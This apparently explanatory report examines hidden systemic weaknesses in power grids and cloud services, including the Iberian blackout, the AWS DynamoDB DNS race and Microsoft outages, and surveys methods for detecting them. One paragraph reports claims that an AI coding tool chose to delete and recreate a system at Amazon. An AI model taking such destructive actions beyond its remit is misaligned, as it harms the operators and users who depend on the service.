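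Two utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the note, and Iberdrola supplied many of the measurements. The note's summary discusses the operator's planning and switching in detail but does not mention the conventional generators that missed their reactive-power targets. The figures are still useful, and the panel agrees that voltage control was inadequate, but the choice of what to examine favours the sponsors.

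Both complaints may be justified. A grid with few generators able to control voltage depends more on each one, so poor performance by any of them does more harm.

The Spanish regulator, the CNMC, has opened cases against companies on both sides. The most serious include those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). In October 2026 the CNMC criticised Red Eléctrica for poor coordination and warned that nobody had ever fully tested the process for restoring power (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

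Legal responsibility for the blackout remains unsettled. The first fines the CNMC has proposed are for minor infringements, with a maximum of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

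Maturana and Blackburn (2026) describe a political argument over whether Spain relied too heavily on renewable energy. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) likewise rejects claims that too much renewable energy or too little inertia caused the collapse. The panel's findings support both, though the way Spain's rules made renewable plants operate did contribute.

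### What the investigators could not establish

Investigators can reconstruct the order of events very precisely when instruments share an accurate clock, but a reading still may not show what caused what. Near Badajoz, a recorder showed 435.4 kV when the first plants disconnected. Such instruments calculate each value over a short period, so the reading may already include the effect of the disconnection and does not prove that high voltage caused it.

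Missing data was a larger problem. According to Modern Power Systems, the panel struggled to get good records from several Spanish generating companies and local network operators, and some information was still missing when it published its factual report in October 2025. Gaps in the data kept the panel from finding the cause of some disconnections, pv magazine reports. Only two solar inverter makers supplied figures, both voluntarily. The panel could therefore show that rooftop solar disconnected as voltage rose, but could only estimate the total.

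The panel's membership is another possible concern. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) shows that the panel included staff from Red Eléctrica and the CNMC, although experts from Austria and Hungary led it. People from the organisations involved have essential knowledge but also an interest in the result. Publishing the measurements and models would let outsiders check the conclusions.

The investigation of one blackout cannot show how often a system-wide weakness leads to disaster. Investigators start with a failure and work backwards, so they see the warning signs that came before it but not the many days when similar signs appeared and no failure followed. Estimating the risk would require records of those days as well.

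European rules make such records hard to obtain, because expert panels examine only incidents graded scale 2 or 3, the top two grades. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026) includes a section of the final report that explains how the panel graded each event. The swings before the blackout violated none of the criteria. Voltage in Spain exceeded 110% of normal for 16 seconds, but this counts as a violation only after 30 seconds. The transformer failure near Granada was a scale 0 event. If the cascade had stopped there, no European panel would have investigated, though the same narrow margins and faulty settings would have remained.

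The panel recommends that grid operators check the cause of every unexpected plant disconnection, even on an ordinary day. This would probably have exposed some of the wrong protection settings in Spain, where high voltage had caused plants to disconnect before. The recommendation is voluntary. The experience in Virginia also suggests that investigation alone is not enough. NERC had explained the counting rule by January 2025, but eighteen months later a single fault removed more than twice as much demand.

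## Investigations of cloud outages

Cloud outages are easier to investigate than blackouts in one respect, because a single company usually owns all the programs involved and keeps their logs, but the same company also writes the report. One of the most detailed reports is *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, which covers an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 19 and 20 October 2025. The outage began when a database's internet address disappeared. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half.

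### How the address disappeared

Many of Amazon's own services keep track of their work in the database, DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates its name into numerical addresses. These addresses belong to load balancers, machines that spread requests over many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, so software keeps them up to date.

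Two kinds of program share this job. A Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. Three Enactors, each in a separate group of data centres, pick up the latest plan and copy it into the directory, one name at a time. They work independently so that updates continue if one fails.

On the night of 19 October, two Enactors, here called A and B, got in each other's way in northern Virginia:

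1. A checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, and began to copy it.
2. A ran into unusually long delays on several names and kept retrying. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans.
3. B picked up one of the newest plans and quickly applied it to every name.
4. B then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At about the same moment, A reached the database's main name and replaced the new plan with its old one.
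6. B's clean-up deleted A's plan, which removed every address for that name.

Programs that looked up the database at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time therefore found no address. A later plan would normally have corrected the record, but deleting the active plan had prevented every Enactor from applying another. Engineers had to repair the system by hand.

Each program had followed its own rule:

| Action | Rule | What the rule ignored |
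|---|---|---|
| A starts to apply its plan | The plan must be newer than the last one applied | The answer can change during a slow job |
| A keeps retrying | Continue until every name has the plan | The plan may have become outdated |
| B applies a newer plan | The same rule as for A | A was still working |
| B deletes A's plan | Remove plans that are many generations old | An old plan may be in use |

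AWS calls the cause a latent race condition, a flaw that does harm only when programs act in an unlucky order. The flaw would have remained even if the Enactors had been replaced with perfect copies, so it was a masked weakness. The race also required two Enactors, so the redundancy that protected the system against losing one made this failure possible.

Rechecking the plan's age just before each change would have made the race less likely, but could have ruled it out only if the check and the change were a single step. A ban on deleting any plan in use would have left the database with an outdated list of addresses instead of none. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race and add protection against incorrect plans. Its summary does not explain why A was so slow or how often similar delays had passed without harm.

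### Why recovery took twelve more hours

Engineers traced the problem to the directory by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records at 2:25. Customers could reach the database again within 15 minutes, but other parts of the system took much longer to recover.

| Part of the system | Trouble began | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Database address | 11:48 p.m. | 2:25 to 2:40 a.m. |
| Leases on physical servers | 11:48 p.m. | 5:28 a.m. |
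| Network settings for new servers | 6:21 a.m. | 10:36 a.m. |
| Load balancers | 5:30 a.m. | 9:36 a.m., with automatic failover off until 2:09 p.m. |
| Server launches at the full rate | 11:48 p.m. | 1:50 p.m. |

Amazon's customers rent virtual servers that run on Amazon's physical servers. A management program holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes through a check that needs the DynamoDB database. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, so a customer who watched only those would have seen no problem. But no new virtual server could start on a physical server without a lease.

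When the database came back, the managers tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this metastable failure. At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the managers, which emptied their queues.

The backlog then moved to the program that sends each new server its network settings. Servers started but could not connect to anything, because their settings arrived late.

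Because of this delay, the load balancers' health checks tested new servers before their settings had arrived. A check could fail on a working machine and succeed the next time, so working machines repeatedly left and rejoined the directory. The extra work slowed the health-check system, and the delays triggered automatic failover, which took more capacity out of service. The connection errors stopped when engineers turned failover off. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove through failover. Because each load balancer has its own limit, many of them could still remove a lot of capacity together.

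Some customers of Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, waited even longer. Redshift automatically replaces servers whose credentials have expired, but it could not launch the replacements. The last affected warehouses recovered at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 25 hours after the address was restored.

Earlier uptime figures would have given little warning of the outage. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant, Roman Siewko, who put uptime at 99.84% over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95% over five years. Downtime of 0.16% over a year is 14 hours, almost all of it from this one outage. A week earlier, the one-year uptime figure would have been close to 100%.

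### How often outages sustain themselves

The best evidence across incidents comes from the 2022 survey of metastable failures by Huang and colleagues. They found 21 such failures in hundreds of public incident reports and added one from Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations.

The paper's text lists 11 of the 21 public cases (52%) as sustained by retries. Its table includes a twelfth, an AWS outage in December 2021, which would raise the share to 57%. Other failures had different causes. In the Twitter case, the servers' routine freeing of unused memory kept their capacity low.

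Engineers' mistakes and existing bugs triggered about 45% of the failures, and surges in demand about 35%. Many had more than one trigger. The outages lasted from about ten minutes to just over three days, most often between four and ten hours. In more than 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, as AWS did in 2025.

The survey cannot show what share of all outages are metastable, because companies rarely publish reports on small ones. Its most useful figure covers only AWS, where metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade. With so few cases, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from under a tenth to over a half. Many of the reports lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement and marked several cases as only plausible. The survey could also miss the failures without overload that Farahbakhsh and colleagues include.

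Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, reaches a similar conclusion about overload in a less formal review, *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*. The review sorts most major incidents into three areas: resources that reach their limits, network routing, and security systems that block legitimate users. It also counts systems added for reliability as a lasting source of risk because they make the whole more complex. The AWS outage fits this well, since the Enactors, health checks and failover involved all existed to keep services running.

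### Health checks that miss the failure

In a *grey failure*, a system's own health checks show no problem while at least one of its users sees it failing. Huang, Guo and colleagues proposed this definition in *Gray Failure* (2017) after studying incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

The usual reason is that the check does not test what users need. In one type of Azure incident, virtual servers lost their network connections, but the monitoring program received their signals through the host machine instead of that network, so the failure went undetected until users complained. Hardware can have the same problem. Borrill describes a type of connection inside computers that can drop to less than a twelfth of its normal speed without reporting an error, so a test of whether it is "up" still passes.

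Grey failure can make redundancy harmful. Suppose a web request needs answers from m servers, and each answer travels through one of n network switches chosen at random. The chance that the request uses a particular switch is

1 − ((n − 1) ÷ n)^m

When a request contacts 100 servers, each through a randomly chosen switch, the chance that it uses any particular switch is almost 100% with 4 switches and 99.8% with 16. If a switch stops completely, the network routes traffic around it, so extra switches help. But if a switch silently loses some of its traffic, the network keeps using it, and nearly every request may be delayed. If each switch is faulty in this way 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will be faulty 4% of the time with 4 switches and 15% of the time with 16.

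Automatic recovery can also spread the damage. One Azure data server was running out of space, but a reporting bug hid this from the storage manager, which kept sending it data. The server crashed, rebooted and crashed again until another program took it out of service. This reduced the total space available, so more servers filled up, crashed repeatedly and were taken out of service. Rebooting a crashed server and retiring one that keeps crashing are both sensible rules, but here they caused the failure to spread from one server to others.

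GitHub, which stores software code, had a similar gap in its monitoring in August 2026. According to the company's account, quoted in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026), a helper program attached to one of GitHub's services reached its limit on simultaneous work. The software that should have added capacity was monitoring the service but not the helper's limits. The problem spread until it overloaded four load-balancing machines, and the incident lasted almost eight hours.

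Grey failure overlaps with masking but is not the same thing. It can affect a single machine, and replacing one faulty part would often fix it. It is unclear how common grey failure is. The 2017 paper attributes most cloud incidents to it based on its authors' experience at Azure, but gives no count. In the talk *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) still blamed it for major breakdowns.

### Microsoft's email outage of November 2026

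On 12 November 2026, most users of Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, lost access to their mailboxes. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a defect in the gateway servers that connect users to the service. The defect made servers stop responding under heavy load.

An update in July introduced the defect, and Microsoft saw no effect for more than three months after the rollout began, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026). The outage came when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the email gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have been harmless without the defect. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026)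 puts the loss of capacity at 14%. Each remaining server would then have carried about 16% more traffic, not counting the Teams traffic.

During a Microsoft 365 outage, the service automatically redirected traffic away from servers that had stopped responding. *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage* (Noureen, 2026) lists this automated failover among the contributing causes, and Slashdot reports that more than 80% of the affected gateway servers failed. Redirecting traffic works well when a few servers break for unrelated reasons, but these servers shared a defect that extra load triggered, so the failures cascaded.

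iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that tests had not exposed the weakness, partly because the newer servers in production were more vulnerable than those in the test labs. Unlike the AWS race, this was a conventional software defect. But it came with the gateways' shared configuration, so replacing a failed server with an identical one would not have fixed it.

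A smaller Azure outage that July involved two programs, according to a summary of Microsoft's review by Messageware, a software vendor. One program converted engineers' maintenance requests into instructions and wrongly added extra devices. The other was supposed to check that the work was safe, but it checked the faulty instructions instead of the original request. It approved them, and the maintenance cut off a data centre from Microsoft's wider network.

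The reported cases involving AI are less relevant because each concerns a single agent and the people using it. After outages at Amazon's online shop, the company said one incident involved AI, with an engineer following wrong advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal guide. According to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026), an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting. The Decoder reports another case in which staff said an AI coding tool had chosen to delete and recreate a system, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls.

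### What operators publish

These disputes show why an operator's report needs to be checked against outside evidence, since the company has customers to reassure and may face compensation claims. AWS's summary is unusually open about design mistakes, but it includes no logs that outsiders could use to test its explanation.

Outside measurements can check some claims. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) used internet traffic data to study the Microsoft outage and found that repeated connection attempts by users' software delayed recovery. The outage lasted almost 18 hours in that data and nearly 24 hours by Microsoft's own figure, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, so the company does not seem to have understated the duration. However, traffic data can't confirm the defect inside the servers.

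Many incidents never get a detailed public report. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) collected what was public about nine incidents from one week that November. Hochstein found no technical explanation for the incidents at Anthropic, United Airlines and Marriott. Microsoft's full report was officially open only to its customers.

The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often automated agents bring down a service together. Ordinary causes also account for some of the largest outages. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes drone strikes, a cooling failure and a damaged power cable. It also includes a Cloudflare clean-up job that treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything, and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses. As with blackouts, estimating how often agents cause outages together would also require records of near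 misses, such as any nights when a slow Enactor finished just before the clean-up began.

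## Finding hidden weaknesses before a system is put to use

Engineers can also look for system-wide weaknesses before a failure. Their methods differ in cost, in how much they depend on an accurate model, and in whether they can find interactions that nobody thought to list.

### Removing one component at a time

Grid operators mostly use *contingency analysis*, which means calculating whether a grid survives the loss of any one component (N-1) or several (N-k). *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes the N-1 rule as the basis of operating standards at NERC and ENTSO-E.

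An N-1 study starts from a model of the grid in its normal state. A program removes one line, transformer or generator, recalculates the power flows, and checks whether any flow or voltage is outside its limits. A thorough study also checks whether small disturbances would die away and whether the grid has split into islands. The program then restores the component and removes the next one. In an N-2 study, it removes a second component before restoring the first.

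Gràcia-Calvo, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks*, ran both studies on a standard test grid with 239 components. They covered every pair of components in both orders, which took 57,122 calculations and about five hours on eight 48-core computers. The outcome was severe in 9.85% of cases.

That share overstates how much an N-1 study would miss. The researchers scored each component's risk from its failure rate and the severe cases that involved it, and seven lines shared the top score of about 1.47. If each pair counts twice, their formula gives exactly 1.472 for a line whose loss is severe both on its own and together with any other component. Seven such lines would account for about 3,300 of the 5,629 severe cases, and a thorough N-1 study would have identified all seven.

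The calculation also assumes that components fail independently, so it leaves out cases such as a storm that brings down two lines on the same tower. Settings that components share are even harder to include. In northern Virginia, a study that simulated the loss of the faulty line would have found a healthy grid unless its model also included the data centres' rule for counting voltage dips.

### Searching for dangerous combinations

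A grid with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and 41 billion sets of four. At the speed of the cluster above, checking all the pairs would take about two days, the triples 20 months and the sets of four around 400 years. The answers would be useless by then, because the load on the grid would have changed, and a combination that is harmless at low load can be dangerous at high load.

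One way to find dangerous pairs of failures faster is to rule out safe pairs in bulk. Kaplunovich and Turitsyn (2013), in *Fast selection of N-2 contingencies for online security assessment*, used a linear model, in which the effect of losing two components follows from the effects of losing each one. If the worst individual effects combined are too small to overload any line, the pair is safe and needs no further calculation. On a model of the Polish grid, this reduced 5,341,546 pairs of lines to 5,750 candidates, of which 524 were dangerous. The method cannot miss a dangerous pair within its linear model, but that model leaves out voltage collapse, and the method does not yet extend to the loss of three components.

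Kaplunovich and Turitsyn found that the number of dangerous pairs of generators can grow quickly as load rises. At normal load, 89 pairs were dangerous. With 5% more load and generation there were 1,473, and with 10% more there were 5,492. Most of these pairs overloaded the same line, which was already close to its limit.

For larger sets, Eppstein and Hines (2012), in *A "Random Chemistry" Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure*, start with a set of outages big enough to cause a blackout and strip it down:

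1. Disconnect 80 random branches, meaning lines or transformers, in a simulator. If the grid survives, draw another 80.
2. Keep a random half of the set and run the simulator again. If the grid now survives, try a different half, up to 20 times in all.
3. Repeat until 20 branches remain, then cut the set by about a third at a time until it has five.
4. Restore the remaining branches one at a time, and leave out any that the blackout does not need.

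The method finds a minimal dangerous set of two to five branches, which cause a blackout if they all go out of service but not if any one of them stays in service. It works because most larger sets that contain a dangerous set also cause a cascade (Clarfeld and Eppstein, 2019, *Group-Testing on Hypergraphs with Variable-Cost Tests*).

On a Polish grid model with 2,896 branches, the algorithm needed about 151 simulations to find a dangerous pair of branches, while random testing would need about 12,476. It found 148,243 minimal sets of branches, including 336 pairs. One branch appeared in a third of those pairs, and 93% of branches appeared in none, so a few upgrades might remove much of the danger from pairs.

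Common shortcuts would have missed many of these sets. Ignoring branches that carry less than 50 MW would have missed 12% of the dangerous pairs and 83% of the dangerous sets of five, because a minor line can matter once several others are out. A standard formula for overloads flagged 186,428 pairs, but only 220 led to a large cascade in the simulator. The formula missed the other 116 dangerous pairs because it does not work when an outage splits the grid.

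The more often the algorithm finds sets it has already found, the more complete its list is likely to be. It made more than 700,000 successful runs after finding its last new pair. But most of the sets of four and five it was finding when the search ended were still new, so a great many probably remain undiscovered.

The list also depends on what counts as a blackout. Eppstein and Hines counted a blackout when at least 10% of the grid's nodes separated from the main part. In *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014) used a loss of 5% of demand instead. They also prepared the grid model differently, and they found 540 dangerous pairs. The method may be more useful for comparing remedies than for counting dangerous combinations. Rezaei and colleagues estimated that halving the outage probabilities of three lines would cut the risk of a large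 cascade by 33%, again assuming that lines fail independently.

In *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026) trained a generative model to propose severe combinations of outages for the grid's current state. With six outages on a 39-node grid, their method took 0.009 minutes but examined only 200 proposals, while checking every combination took 197 minutes. Around 90% of the proposals that a power-flow program could solve were in the severe range.

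The theoretical guarantee that nearly all proposals will be severe, given enough of them, is less convincing. If 5% of all combinations are severe and the model copies the true distribution perfectly, only about 5% of its proposals will be severe. Even a list containing only severe cases would not show how many others the model had missed.

### Guarantees built from parts

A certificate makes the search unnecessary. An engineer checks a condition on each unit, and if every unit meets it, a theorem guarantees that the whole system is stable.

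The simplest example is the small-gain test for two units that feed each other. A unit's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal at any frequency. If the gains are 0.8 and 1.1, their product is 0.88, which is below 1, so a disturbance shrinks by at least 12% on each trip around the loop. The pair is stable even though the second unit amplifies signals on its own. If the second unit's gain is 1.4, the product is 1.12 and the pair fails the test.

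Failing the test does not prove that the pair is unstable. Let x be the first unit's deviation from its target, and suppose it changes at the rate

−x + 0.8 × (output of the second unit)

The second unit multiplies x by 1.1 or 1.4, and its output can either reinforce the deviation or oppose it. The deviation then changes at these rates:

| Product of gains | Second unit reinforces | Second unit opposes |
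|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 | −0.12x, dies away | −1.88x, dies away |
| 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 | +0.12x, grows | −2.12x, dies away |

The test uses only the size of the gains, so it has to allow for the worse column. It rejects a pair with a product of 1.12, even though that pair would have settled faster than either pair that passes.

Another condition is *passivity*. A passive unit never gives back more energy than it has taken in, so a network of passive units has no source of energy to make an oscillation grow. This is true whatever the network's layout, which is useful for a grid that changes every day.

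Assume-guarantee contracts apply the same approach to software and operating rules. Each contract states what a unit assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. PJM's draft exception for sites that count voltage dips could form half of such a contract, since the site guarantees to stay connected on the assumption that there are no more than six dips in 90 seconds. A power line's owner might guarantee that the line causes no more than six in that time. An engineer then has to check that the guarantees cover the assumptions. Here they do not, because a second damaged line could push the total above six.

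Contracts need particular care when they are circular, meaning that each side's promise depends on what the other side does. For example, a server may promise to answer on time if clients do not resend their requests, while the clients promise not to resend if answers arrive on time. In a retry storm, answers arrive late and clients resend, so neither side's assumption holds. The service is down even though neither side has broken its contract. Besides showing that each side keeps its contract, a sound proof must show that the system starts in a good state and that no disturbance covered by the proof can break both assumptions at once.

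### Certifying grids with many inverters

Much of the recent work on certificates concerns the inverters that connect solar farms, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. Manufacturers keep the inverters' control software secret, and there are many units. Great Britain's transmission grid has nearly 10,000 wind turbines but only a few hundred conventional generators, according to *Plug-and-Play Stability Certificates Compliant with Black-Box Models of Devices* (Vorobev, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2026).

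Vorobev and colleagues placed ten identical inverters at random points on a simulated 39-node grid. They varied the inverters' *droop*, which sets how far frequency and voltage fall as an inverter's output rises. With a frequency droop of 5% and a voltage droop of 1%, only 8 of 200 random placements were stable. An engineer who tested only one of those eight would have approved settings that failed in almost all the others. Lowering the frequency droop to 4% raised the number of stable placements to 36.

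More random tests would not rule out unstable placements, because over 20 million placements are possible. Even if 200 random placements were all stable, the upper 95% confidence bound on the unstable share would be 1.5%, or about 300,000 placements.

The certificate instead uses each device's *admittance*, which describes the current that flows in response to a small swing in voltage. At each frequency, the admittance is a two-by-two matrix, Y. The test is whether

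mY + (mY)ᴴ

is positive definite, roughly the matrix version of being greater than zero. The symbol ᴴ means swapping rows with columns and reversing the sign of the imaginary parts. The matrix m can vary with frequency but is the same for every device and line. When m is the identity matrix, the test is the standard one for passivity.

If a grid known to be stable were gradually turned into the real one, it could become unstable only by passing through a point where some oscillation neither grows nor dies away. The condition rules out any such point, so the real grid is stable too. Because the admittances of the devices and lines add together, an engineer can check each device and line separately.

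Vorobev and colleagues tested three pairs of droop settings from the certified range, and all 200 random placements were stable with each pair. Each device type needs one check, so 10,000 inverters of ten types need ten checks, plus checks on the lines. A manufacturer can measure a new product's admittance and test it against m without seeing any competitor's design.

The guarantee covers only small disturbances, so it would not cover a voltage dip deep enough to make equipment disconnect, like the one in Virginia. It also depends on the grid's operating conditions. *Decentralized Stability Certificates in IBR-Dominated Grids* (Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows that certificates designed for a lightly loaded grid can overstate stability when the grid is under stress.

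They derived a certificate that includes the load on each line. If the voltages at both ends of every line are equal, and every line has the same angle θ between its ends, the highest voltage-droop gain it permits is proportional to

1 ÷ (1/cos θ − 1)

Increasing the angle from 10 to 30 degrees nearly triples the power on a line but cuts the permitted gain to a tenth. Settings that an engineer certified at low demand might therefore no longer guarantee stability at peak demand, though the grid would not necessarily become unstable. The formula assumes lines without losses and a simplified inverter.

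### Are certificates too strict to use?

The main objection to certificates is that they reject too many good designs. An operator who insisted on strict passivity, for example, would have to turn away equipment that works, because ordinary droop-controlled inverters fail the passivity test at low frequencies whatever their droop settings. *Relative-Degree Wall Restricts Passivity-Based Stability Analysis in Inverter-Dominant Grids* (2026) adds that the standard passivity method excludes many of the most detailed inverter models altogether.

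One reply is to use more information about each unit. *Gain and Phase* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines limits on how much a unit amplifies a signal with limits on how much it shifts the signal's timing. According to the paper, these conditions are far less strict than passivity, and real equipment can generally meet them. In *Decentralized Small Gain and Phase Stability Conditions for Grid-Forming Converters*, Cifelli and Anta (2025) disagree about inverters that set the grid's voltage and frequency themselves, which often fall outside the theory at low frequencies. They propose a change of coordinates that helps.

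Another response is to search for a better m. *Dynamic Passivity Multipliers for Plug-and-Play Stability Certificates of Converter-Dominated Grids* (2026) lets m vary smoothly with frequency and certifies a much wider range of settings without changing the inverters. *Systematic SDP Search for Decentralized Stability Certificates* (Gorbunov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns the choice of m into an optimisation problem that a computer can solve completely. A failed search at some frequency proves that no m of that kind exists, so the engineer can stop looking and change the inverter or the method. The best m in that paper certified a frequency droop of 2% with a voltage droop of 1%, which simpler versions did not cover.

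Some of the certified limit's apparent strictness may also be justified. Gorbunov and colleagues estimated this strictness by increasing the droop settings until at least one of 200 random placements became unstable, then comparing that point with the certified limit. But random tests can miss unstable placements, so some of the settings between the two may be dangerous.

The objection is therefore strong against plain passivity and weaker against the newer certificates. The newer evidence is still narrow. Both sets of placement tests used the same basic inverter model on the same 39-node grid, and the computer checks the condition only at sampled frequencies. A real grid would need a single m that suits many manufacturers' products, and Vorobev and colleagues leave the search for one to future research.

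### Looking for the likeliest failure

In *adaptive stress testing*, a program learns to steer a simulation towards failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the method's use on prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to tell pilots how to avoid other aircraft.

The testers first had to define failure. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), they chose a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulator included models of the sensors, aircraft and pilots, all with random variation. The search program controlled these only indirectly, by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random-number generators. It used reinforcement learning to choose better seeds based on the results.

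A run that ended without a near collision received an infinitely bad score. Any other run's score was the sum of the log probabilities of its steps, so the program favoured likely routes to failure over unlikely ones. Suppose one near collision requires a single event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another requires three independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 50. The second has a probability of 1 in 125,000, so the first would score higher.

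The team tested encounters involving two or three aircraft. Encounters with three are harder to handle because a manoeuvre that avoids one aircraft can lead towards another. In separate tests, the team compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace, to find encounters that only one of them handled badly. They reported their results to the developers to guide the design and assess its risks. ACAS X has since become the next international standard.

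This method can find an interaction that nobody listed, as long as the simulator can produce it. An operator could define failure as the loss of 2,000 MW of demand and have the program search for a sequence of faults that causes it. But if the simulated data centres had no rule for counting dips, the search could not find the weakness in Virginia. A search that finds no failure also doesn't prove that the system is safe, because the program may not have tried the faults that would cause one.

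Comparing two versions of a system could be especially useful for software updates. The old version provides a baseline for normal performance, so the search can focus on failures the update introduces.

### Breaking a live service on purpose

Cloud companies can use fault injection to test the real system instead of a model of it, as researchers have also done with teams of language-model agents. Engineers call this *chaos engineering* when they do it on live services. *Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and van den Heuvel, 2024) reviews 96 academic and industry sources on the practice.

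A typical experiment starts with a prediction, for example that customers won't notice if one recommendation server stops. Engineers break that server for a small share of users and compare those users with a group whose service is unchanged. The experiment stops automatically if the service exceeds a limit the engineers set in advance, such as a maximum error rate. They tend to run it when the people who could repair any damage are at work.

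Engineers choosing which faults to inject face the same problem of combinations as grid operators. *FastFI* (2026) describes a method, used at Netflix, that looks for the smallest combinations of faults that could make a request fail. Suppose a request needs service B and either service A or its backup C. The smallest combinations are then B alone, and A and C together. Testing those two covers all the ways to break the request, whereas testing every combination of the three services would take seven experiments.

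These safeguards can make an experiment too small to reveal a failure that depends on scale. The server described earlier can answer 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. If engineers delay the answers to 1% of requests and those clients each try once more, the server receives 282.8 requests a second, which is well within its capacity. It becomes overloaded only when clients repeat more than about 7% of requests. A test on 1% of users would therefore succeed even though the server was still vulnerable to a retry storm.

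How much fault injection reduces outages is harder to determine. Companies that use it probably also invest more in monitoring and repair, so a low number of outages would not show which effort helped. A company could measure the effect by randomly choosing which of its services to test, then comparing outages in the tested and untested services a year later. Engineers must also fix the weaknesses they find, and *FastFI* notes that earlier studies gave limited guidance on how to use the results to make services more robust.

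### Which weaknesses each method can find

| Method | Main cost | What it must model correctly | Can it find an unlisted interaction? | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-1 study | One calculation per component | The whole grid | No | The modelled grid survives each listed outage |
| Random chemistry | About 150 simulations per dangerous pair, more for larger sets | The grid and how cascades spread | Yes, among listed components | The search found no dangerous set |
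| Certificate | One check per type of device and line | Each device's response | Yes, between certified devices | A guarantee, within the theorem's assumptions |
| Adaptive stress testing | Many simulated runs | The whole system and its surroundings | Yes, if the simulator can produce it | The search found no failure |
| Fault injection | Staff time and some risk to customers | Nothing, if the test uses the live system | Yes, if an injected fault triggers it | The service survived those faults at that scale |

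The cheapest way to test for a weakness like the one in Virginia would probably be to borrow the idea of fault injection and apply it to a single site. A laboratory could subject a data centre's backup power system to the same six voltage dips in 82 seconds that the line's reclosing controls caused. This would expose the counting rule even if nobody knew about it beforehand, but somebody would have to think of replaying the whole sequence.

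The race condition that removed Amazon's database address would be harder to catch. Stopping one of the Enactors, the programs that update the directory, would not reveal it, because the others would carry on. Engineers would have to slow one down while the others kept working, and repeat the test until its late update coincided with another's clean-up. A simulator that controlled the timing of each step could search for that coincidence directly, treating an empty address record as a failure.

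## Watching a running system for warning signs

A study or test describes a system at one point in time. Demand, weather and software keep changing, so operators also look for signs of trouble in live measurements. Some methods for doing this need no model of the system, which helps when the weakness lies in an interaction nobody modelled.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

An *early-warning signal* is a statistical change in measured data that tends to precede a sudden loss of stability. The most studied signals come from *critical slowing down*, in which a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. New disturbances then arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded.

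Suppose each reading keeps a fraction φ of the last deviation from normal and adds a random shock with variance σ². The long-run variance V must then satisfy V = φ²V + σ², so

V = σ² ÷ (1 − φ²)

| Fraction kept, φ | Readings until a deviation halves | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3σ² |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.8σ² |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3σ² |
| 0.95 | 14 | 10.3σ² |

An analyst can estimate φ from the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each reading and the next. Variance alone is ambiguous because it also rises when the shocks get bigger. Shocks 2.8 times as large would raise the variance as much as an increase in φ from 0.5 to 0.95, but would leave the autocorrelation unchanged. Autocorrelation can mislead too, since it rises if the shocks start to last longer.

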